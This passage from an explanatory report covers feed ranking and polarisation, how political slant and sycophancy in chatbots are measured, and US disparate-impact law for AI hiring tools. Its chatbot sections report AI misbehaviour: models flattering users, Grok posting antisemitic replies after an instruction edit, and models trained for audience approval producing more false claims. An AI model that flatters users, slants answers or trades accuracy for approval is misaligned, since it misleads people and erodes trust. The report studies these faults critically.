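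Stray and colleagues also expect a larger effect if a whole platform switches. Users who see less hostility may share less of it, and politicians and publishers may write differently if attacks no longer spread. This is plausible, since European parties told Facebook that its 2018 ranking had pushed them towards attacks, but nobody has tested whether a less divisive ranking would have the reverse effect. The effect could also be smaller. Gauthier and colleagues found that people on X keep following accounts they discovered through an algorithm, so some of the old ranking's influence would remain after a switch.

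### Who decides what counts as hostile

Lowering hostile posts in a feed gives the operator power over political speech. One of the eight signs of hostility used on X was opposition to cooperation between the parties, which a voter might express on principle. Requiring four signs makes a single opinion less likely to lower a post, but the operator still chooses the list and the threshold.

The labels can also be wrong. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly rewarded long comments, and another for profanity because it flagged constructive posts. They did not systematically validate the language model's ratings for *Diverse Approval*. An operator with political interests could deliberately introduce errors in the labels.

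Defenders of lowering hostile posts can argue that every ranking affects which political posts spread, as X's did when it gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like. This is a good argument against treating the existing feed as neutral, but it does not justify any particular definition of hostility. To justify its definition, the operator should publish it and report how many posts from each political side it lowers. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties in how readers responded, but writers on one side could still lose more of their audience.

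The operator can also let users make some of the decisions. Community Notes relies on users' ratings to choose notes, and it publishes its code and data. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) suggests choosing them with digital juries instead, which are panels of users that a platform could select at random. Juries could also settle disputed definitions of hostility, though they would be too slow to judge every post.

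### Whether bridging mutes dissent

A bridging score can work against people who challenge a majority. Suppose that 80% of one side and 20% of the other like an accurate post about police misconduct. If the score is the product of the two shares, the post gets 0.16, about half the score of a post that 55% of each side like. Many causes begin with this pattern of support, and a feed that consistently ranked posts about them lower could make change harder.

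Stray and colleagues reply that their goal is "not to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus" but to make conflict constructive. The rankers that score tone are closer to this goal than those that score agreement, since a calm, well-argued post can do well even if few people share its view. Scoring tone is not neutral either, because *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* penalises moral outrage, which people with a serious grievance have reason to express. The experiment measured readers' attitudes, not which viewpoints lost reach, so it cannot show how much the rankers suppressed dissent.

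An operator can limit the damage by ranking posts lower instead of deleting them, as in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, where people could still find the posts if they kept scrolling. It could also apply the score only to recommended posts from accounts the user does not follow. That would protect dissenters' existing audiences but leave more hostile posts in place.

### Division without engagement ranking

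Some researchers doubt that ranking is the root of the problem. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built a minimal social network of language models, each with a written persona, that could post, repost and follow one another. Even without a ranking that maximised engagement, the simulated users formed echo chambers, a small elite received most of the attention, and users with extreme politics had disproportionate influence. If following and reposting are enough to divide people, reordering posts does not address a major cause of division.

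The mechanism is credible, and it fits the evidence that followed accounts have lasting effects. But it is unclear how much division it produces among real people, because simulated users can behave differently for artificial reasons. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) argues that the way researchers write the personas drives polarisation in such simulations. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for researchers to test whether results hold when they change the set-up, such as how much the simulated users remember and how many posts they see. Simulations can also understate division. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that language models often drift towards consensus in simulated debates where real users would keep arguing.

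The experiments with real users are better evidence on the narrower question of whether ranking affects division at all. They changed only what people saw, and users' feelings towards the other party shifted slightly. Ranking can therefore be one cause of division, even if networks would produce some division without it.

Simulations are more useful for choosing what to test. Recruitment alone for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge cost more than $400,000 and required contacting over 250,000 people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) proposes comparing candidate changes on simulated users first and taking only the promising ones to human trials. An operator who does this should also include in the human trials a few changes that performed badly in the simulation, to check whether the simulation separates good changes from bad ones.

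## Measuring and correcting political slant and flattery in chatbots

A feed arranges what other people have written. A chatbot writes its own text, so its operator cannot make it less divisive by moving posts down a list. Two faults matter here. Political slant is a systematic lean towards one side in what the chatbot says. Sycophancy is its tendency to agree with or flatter whoever is using it. Suppose that two users rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and that a conversation can move each of them by 5 points:

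| Effect of the chatbot | First user | Second user | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Slant: both move towards its side | 25 | 65 | 40 |
| Flattery: each moves further the way they lean | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| Moderation: each moves towards the middle | 35 | 65 | 30 |

The slanted chatbot shifts people's average opinion but does not polarise them, while the flattering one polarises them and leaves the average unchanged. None of these figures measures affective polarisation.

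### How a chatbot acquires a slant

The people who wrote a model's training text are not a balanced sample of voters. If most articles about a tax use its supporters' terms, the model will tend to use those terms too.

Post-training adds the preferences of the people who rate answers. In a common method, raters compare two answers, and a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

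P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 60% of raters lean left and every rater picks the answer closer to their own views. The left-leaning answer wins 60% of the comparisons, so it scores higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the odds of the left-leaning one become e^(0.405/β). With β at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives the left-leaning answer 98% of the time. Training has amplified the raters' modest majority, much as a hiring cut-off turned a small difference in scores into a large difference in selection. In comparisons of real models before and after fine-tuning, the fine-tuned version generally leans further left.

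Flattery can arise in the same way, because raters like answers that agree with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes chatbots' agreeableness partly to training on human feedback. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and that users trusted and preferred the flattering versions.

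In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained of flattery. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes OpenAI's admission that some versions were "overly flattering or agreeable".

### The Grok episode

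An operator can also change a chatbot's politics by editing a few lines of instructions. On 8 July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Adolf Hitler. Four days later xAI apologised and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, to the code that supplied Grok's instructions on X. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

xAI tested variations of the instructions and traced the behaviour to three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritise engaging the user over its core values and to reinforce hateful views already in a thread. The company removed the code and promised to publish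 the new instructions.

If xAI's account is right, the episode was direct misalignment, because the company disowned the result. xAI had a strong interest in presenting the posts as an accident, but it quoted the exact lines, which makes its explanation easier to check. It identified what triggered the behaviour but not why the model was so easily influenced. Operators should test any change to an instruction about tone on hostile conversations as well as polite ones before adopting it, because telling a model to match the user's tone is unsafe when the user is hostile.

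### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a developer rewards a model for winning customers, voters or followers. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had GPT-4o-mini simulate audiences by playing 20 personas. For each product, candidate or news story, the personas chose between two messages, and each model was trained on the majority's choice. In the version shown here, they also trained each model to predict the personas' comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or misleading claims.

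| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the election messages also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained one attacked "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. The models became less truthful even though they were instructed to stick to the facts.

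The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. In the same task, Llama gained followers while its disinformation fell, so the trade-off is not inevitable. The paper's summary also combines results from different runs, setting Llama's 4.9% gain in votes beside a 22.3% rise in disinformation from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points.

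El and Zou tested the models' appeal on real people only for sales, where participants preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons. Nobody has shown that the election messages would win real votes or make real voters more hostile. The experiment is better evidence of how training changes models than of how the public responds to them. It shows that rewarding a model only for approval can make it produce more falsehoods, even if the developer didn't ask for them.

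### Questionnaires, mirrored requests and users' ratings

The simplest way to measure slant is to give the chatbot a political questionnaire. In February and March 2026, Danish researchers tested models including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Qwen on statements from candidate tests, the quizzes that match voters with politicians. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

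A questionnaire is easy to repeat, but it forces the model to take positions it might never volunteer, and those positions may not predict how it performs other tasks. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) also had models classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. For an operator who uses a model to label posts for a feed, that difference matters more than the model's own political opinions.

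Mirrored requests test whether a chatbot helps each political side equally. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics for *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), such as a request for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and another for an essay defending the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded how similar the two answers in each pair were in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. All the models in the table have since been superseded.

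| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with the company's own instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four as similar. The difference in instructions matters for the rest of the ranking, because Anthropic found that instructions can noticeably change the scores, and GPT-5 ran without any. Using Claude as a grader seems to matter less. GPT-5's judgments of even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the two graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

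A chatbot that flatters its users can do very well on a test of even treatment. If it writes an equally enthusiastic and one-sided essay for each party, it treats the parties evenly, but each user sees only their own side's arguments. Anthropic therefore reports separately how often answers acknowledged the opposing view: 46% of the time for Claude Opus 4.1, 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4. A low figure isn't necessarily a fault, since some requests were for persuasive essays or jokes.

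OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that covers flattery more directly. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, on whether it does any of the following:

- dismisses the user's viewpoint
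- amplifies the user's political stance
- presents political opinions as its own
- covers one side where several views are legitimate
- refuses to answer without a valid reason

o3 and GPT-4o had the worst average bias scores, at 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

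OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If 1% of answers concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones. The test also excludes answers that draw on a web search, where the choice of sources could introduce a slant.

A third method is to ask the public. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models to questions on 30 political topics, which produced 180,126 judgments. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of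 Business, users rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

Since the two parties agreed, it is unlikely that Republicans were just objecting to unwelcome answers. But the method measures perceptions, and an accurate answer can look slanted if the facts favour one side. The researchers reply that their topics mostly involved trade-offs between values, which facts alone cannot settle.

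More recent results fit part of this ranking. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* analysis, published by early July 2026, in which many models still showed clear leanings. ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both left-leaning and right-leaning ones. Google's models therefore did comparatively well on mirrored requests, in users' ratings and in the newspaper's test, though these evaluations covered different versions of the models.

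### What neutrality should mean

All these tests assume some idea of neutrality, and people disagree about which one is right. One idea is balance, which means treating each side equally well. This works for questions such as how to weigh liberty against security, but it works badly when one side's claim is false, because an equally convincing case for it would have to mislead. Anthropic limits balance to topics without an empirical or moral consensus, but political camps often disagree about which topics those are.

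Another idea is to aim for accuracy, and accept that correct answers will sometimes please one party more than the other. But many political questions have no correct answer, and a chatbot that presents the majority view among experts as fact can hide a value judgment. A model's accuracy may also differ by side. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that chatbots make less accurate factual claims when they argue for right-wing positions.

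A chatbot could also decline to take sides. Users lose little when it withholds its own opinion, but refusing to discuss the subject can deprive them of useful information. Refusals can also be slanted if they fall mostly on one side's requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both count unjustified refusals against a model.

*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* (Edwards, 2025) argues that OpenAI's test does not match the company's talk of objectivity. Most of the test's five criteria concern the chatbot's manner, such as whether it voices opinions or adopts the user's anger, and an answer could meet those criteria while getting its facts wrong. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall doubts that anyone yet has the tools to settle the matter. Until they do, he writes, executives decide the direction of their models, which could lead to healthy competition between viewpoints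 or to control of political information by a few billionaires. Governments are not obviously better placed to decide. A US executive order requires companies selling to the government to supply unbiased chatbots, but Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) points out that the order defines bias partly by reference to the government's own positions.

An operator can apply different standards to different kinds of questions. It can require the same factual answer whatever the user's politics, comparable help for both sides on questions of value, and no unsolicited opinions. The remaining dispute is over which questions are factual and which are about values. The operator can use bridging here by having people from both parties review the difficult cases, and it can publish the decisions.

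### Whether flattery makes users more extreme

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, another with a version told to validate their views, and another with a version told to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third experiment also included Claude and Gemini.

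The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones did the opposite. Participants nevertheless saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. User complaints are therefore a poor way to detect flattery, and flattering chatbots may get higher satisfaction scores.

The third experiment tested one-sided facts separately from validation without facts. The selection of facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation made the chatbot more enjoyable. An operator who removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts would make the chatbot less pleasant without making it much less polarising.

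These effects come from chatbots instructed to flatter. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest, how much to give away or whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after talking to a standard chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic.

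The standard chatbot flattered users by raising 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that AI advice would push people apart. The more sycophantic version weakened the convergence but did not leave people significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

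Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect flattery and discount it. Suppose the evidence supports a shift of x, the chatbot adds s in the user's favour, and the user subtracts the amount they expect, e. The shift that remains is

x + s − e

If a user expects the chatbot to add 6 points of flattery and it adds 6, the flattery has no effect. If it adds 10, only the extra 4 points influence the user. This would explain why only unusual flattery affected people, and it fits the finding that those who used AI at least weekly converged more. It also implies that people who don't know that chatbots flatter are most at risk.

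The main reason for caution is that most of the 30 decisions had little to do with party loyalty, and people may discount flattery less when it concerns their politics. More reassuringly, Conlon and Schwardmann found no rise in sycophancy over time when they sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Users also rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Rathje and colleagues' finding that participants preferred flattery to disagreement doesn't show that people want ever more flattery.

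### Evidence that chatbots moderate views

*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (2026), by John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, uses tens of thousands of survey responses to test how popular chatbots steer political conversations. He concludes that all of them nudge people away from the most extreme positions, and he found this effect even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics. In the extract published by The Living Library, Grok steers conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steer them towards the centre-left.

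*AI Pandering*, by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), seems to contradict this. The researchers had chatbots talk to invented personas, and the chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts. The pandering was strongest with extreme personas.

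Both findings can be true. Suppose a user's position is 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the chatbot begins at 45 and moves to 60 during the conversation. It has moved towards the user but still argues for a more moderate position than the user's. Whether the user's position changes depends on the arguments and on how much the user discounts the chatbot's agreement. Tests with personas cannot show whether users would change their minds, because personas have no opinions to change.

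A conversation can also change how people feel about the other side without changing their own positions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party and agreed with them.

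Talking to someone from the other party who agreed with them reduced participants' affective polarisation by 5.3 points from an average of 47.5, mainly because they felt warmer towards the other party. Talking to someone from their own party who disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly because they felt cooler towards their own party. Neither conversation changed participants' positions on the issue. At least four weeks later, the effects on affective polarisation had disappeared.

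That experiment had the chatbot play a partisan, which few products do. Ordinary AI assistance has less consistent effects. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), discussing politics with an AI partner did not reduce affective polarisation overall compared with a writing task without AI. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that replies written with ChatGPT's help aligned more closely with the politics of the posts they answered, and that the positions expressed moved further apart while discussions became less hostile.

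### Persuasion in political conversations

A chatbot can be highly persuasive without increasing political polarisation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the most persuasive standard version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

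| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Instruction to provide facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most, in open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The small effect of personal information should ease fears about messages tailored to each voter. More worryingly, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This evidence from real people supports El and Zou's warning, although Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly asked the models to persuade.

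In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters in American, Canadian and Polish elections to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of 100, more than a typical video advertisement does, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary by the researcher Fabio Giglietto. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect in a real campaign could differ.

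Neither study shows that chatbots polarise people. Whether they do depends on which chatbot each person uses. The same persuasive power would push Democrats and Republicans apart if they each chose a chatbot that argued for their own candidate, and bring them closer together if they each used one that argued for the opponent.

### Correcting a chatbot and testing the result

Developers can correct slant in post-training by pairing each request from one side with a mirrored request from the other, answering both equally well, and recruiting raters from both parties. In the earlier example with 60% left-leaning raters, giving each party's raters equal total weight would eliminate the difference in scores. Anthropic also rewards its models for answers that fit written character traits, one of which is that nobody could tell from an answer whether the model was conservative or liberal.

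Most operators cannot retrain the model, so they depend on instructions. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, a simple request for neutrality made answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans. Anthropic warns that instructions are not foolproof. Its neutrality instructions apply to its own Claude app, and businesses that build on its models can set different ones. If an employer or newspaper does so, its chatbot may not match the published scores.

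Operators can also let users make some of the choices. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes tone settings, as well as feedback sessions with groups from across the political spectrum. Tone settings are fairly safe as long as the facts stay the same. Operators can check this by starting otherwise identical conversations with different political introductions, such as "I'm a conservative" and "I'm a progressive", then asking the same factual question and comparing the claims, sources and stated confidence in the answers.

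Only an experiment with users can show whether the chatbot changes their views. The operator asks people on both sides for their position, their certainty and their warmth towards each party, randomly assigns some to the chatbot and the rest to a conversation on a neutral subject, and asks again afterwards and a month later. The change in the distance between the camps is

(R_chatbot − L_chatbot) − (R_control − L_control)

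where R and L are the average positions of right-leaning and left-leaning users. A positive result means that the chatbot pushed them apart. This comparison involves four groups, so it needs more people than a test of persuasion. With a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the distance takes about 500 people in each group, or 2,000 in all. The same data also show whether both camps moved in one direction.

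## What the law requires an operator to show

An operator who never meant to disadvantage anyone can still lose a discrimination case. In American employment law, a claim of disparate treatment requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when the decision came from software that nobody designed to discriminate. A claim of disparate impact does not require intent, as the Supreme Court has interpreted the law since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The employer in that case required a high-school education and a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both excluded Black workers more often than white workers. The trial court had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

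### Three steps and who carries the burden

In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work by race, religion, sex or national origin. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case. The last column applies them to the earlier screening-tool example.

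| What someone must prove | Who must prove it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparity | The applicant | The tool selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B |
| The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The employer | People with high scores do the job better |
| The employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact | The applicant | Another model finds equally good workers with a smaller gap |

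Causation is often the hardest part for an applicant to prove, because software is only one stage of hiring. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and the tool passes 500 from each. Recruiters then interview 300 of those from A and 225 of those from B. The interview rates are 30% and 22.5%, a ratio of 0.75. Only someone with records from both stages could tell that the tool contributed nothing to this gap.

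Age discrimination claims fall under a separate law, which protects people aged 40 and over. An employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII. Since 1978 it has relied on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which treat a selection method with a disparate impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually with a study linking it to job performance. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether this approach was constitutional, and on 9 June the Office answered that it was not.

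The opinion's main objection is that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which concerned a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. White candidates did better, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. The Office reasons that because the government may not discriminate by race, it also may not pressure employers to do so.

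It would therefore keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intent, with three limits:

- A practice meets the test of business necessity if it is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar methods count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
- The applicant must show that the specific practice caused the disparity, from the first complaint onwards.
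- The applicant must identify an alternative that works equally well, taking its cost into account.

Suppose an applicant finds a model that halves the racial gap but is 1% less accurate. On the Office's reading, the employer could refuse it, and a reasonable dispute about whether the model was less accurate would also favour the employer. The Office also objects to the paperwork the Guidelines require, counting between 19 and 34 "essential" items that an employer must document, depending on the type of validation study.

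The opinion also makes corrections riskier. The Office regards even a race-neutral step as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An operator who compared the racial gaps of equally accurate models to choose among them could face that accusation. *Ricci* itself is less sweeping. The Court accepted that, before using a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. Searching for a better model before launch is therefore easier to defend than changing the scores of people who have already applied.

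The first objection to the opinion is that in 1991 Congress reversed part of a Supreme Court ruling and gave employers the burden of proving business necessity. Employers have little left to prove if "necessity" only means "helpful" and most tests count as job-related from the start. The Supreme Court also considered the danger of quotas in 2015, when it allowed disparate-impact claims in housing. It added safeguards, such as a strict causation requirement, but did not limit liability to cases of probable intent. A search for hidden intent would also miss the typical failure of an AI system. Ted's screener, for example, learned bias from old hiring records without any intent on his part to discriminate.

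Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that some former leaders of the agency object to the opinion because they consider it a risk to employers. An employer who stops testing because of it could still face a private lawsuit. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private claims or claims under state law.

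| Source | Position on disparate impact | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, as amended in 1991 | Allows claims, in three steps | Binds employers and courts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down |
| Supreme Court rulings | Allow claims without proof of intent, within limits | Bind lower courts |
| Uniform Guidelines, 1978 | Require validation of methods with an adverse impact | Guide federal agencies, and courts may consult them |
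| Office of Legal Counsel, 2026 | Would limit claims to probable intent | Binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* |

The four-fifths rule comes from the Guidelines and does not appear in the opinion. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the Guidelines for review. Withdrawal would remove the rule's official standing in federal enforcement, but it would not change what an applicant has to prove in court, because the rule was only ever a warning sign and judges also look at statistical significance. An employer still has good reason to calculate the ratio and its margin of error.

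The larger change is that enforcement now depends more on private plaintiffs and the states. Even before the present administration turned against disparate impact, the EEOC had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (Seyfarth Shaw, 2026). In December, the commission also voted 2–1 to end a 1966 requirement that companies with at least 100 employees report the race and sex of their workforce each year, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). Lucas argued that the reports might encourage employers to discriminate, while former Democratic commissioners said that the agency would lose a tool for finding patterns of discrimination, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026).

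### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known private case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software vendor Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its recruiting platform and was rejected every time. The first issue was whether a vendor that makes no job offers can be liable.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that Workday could be sued as the employers' agent, because they had plausibly handed over to it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates for employers. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue.

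At that stage, Mobley had to show only that his account was plausible. Lin relied on the number of rejections and their timing, including one that arrived outside business hours less than an hour after he applied, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These facts suggest automation more strongly than bias. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, independently of the others, about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications. On a platform of this size, that could be many people, so proving discrimination requires a comparison between groups.

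In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. Three more named plaintiffs have joined Mobley, and the claims now include sex discrimination. HR Dive reported that in March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. In July she refused to let the company appeal that ruling early.

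Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 widened the possible liability of vendors. Workday had argued that California's anti-discrimination law did not cover out-of-state residents applying for out-of-state jobs. Lin held that the law can apply because the company allegedly built and ran its tools from its California headquarters. She also held that a vendor is directly liable under that law for its own part in screening, whether or not the employer is liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin allowed one plaintiff to argue that the software treats medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as signs of disability. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the court had not given permission to add it.

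Workday denies wrongdoing. "Our technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits," it said, as quoted by Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. That would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment but not disparate impact, since qualifications can act as proxies for protected traits. The plaintiffs make this argument about Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which the company disputes, according to Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

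In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. Workday's reply of 10 November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), shows how much they still have to prove:

- **Exposure.** Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people in the age claim. Each customer decides whether to switch the features on.
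- **Disparity.** The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case do not include it.
- **Causation.** The expert gave no opinion on causation, and Workday says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject.

Workday also argues that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from the nearly 500 that did not. This comparison is weak, because people join such a lawsuit after failing to get jobs. A useful test would compare how often each group of applicants succeeded with the features on and with them off. No court has yet found that Workday's tools disadvantaged anyone. Lin will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the plaintiffs can proceed as a group.

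### State and city rules

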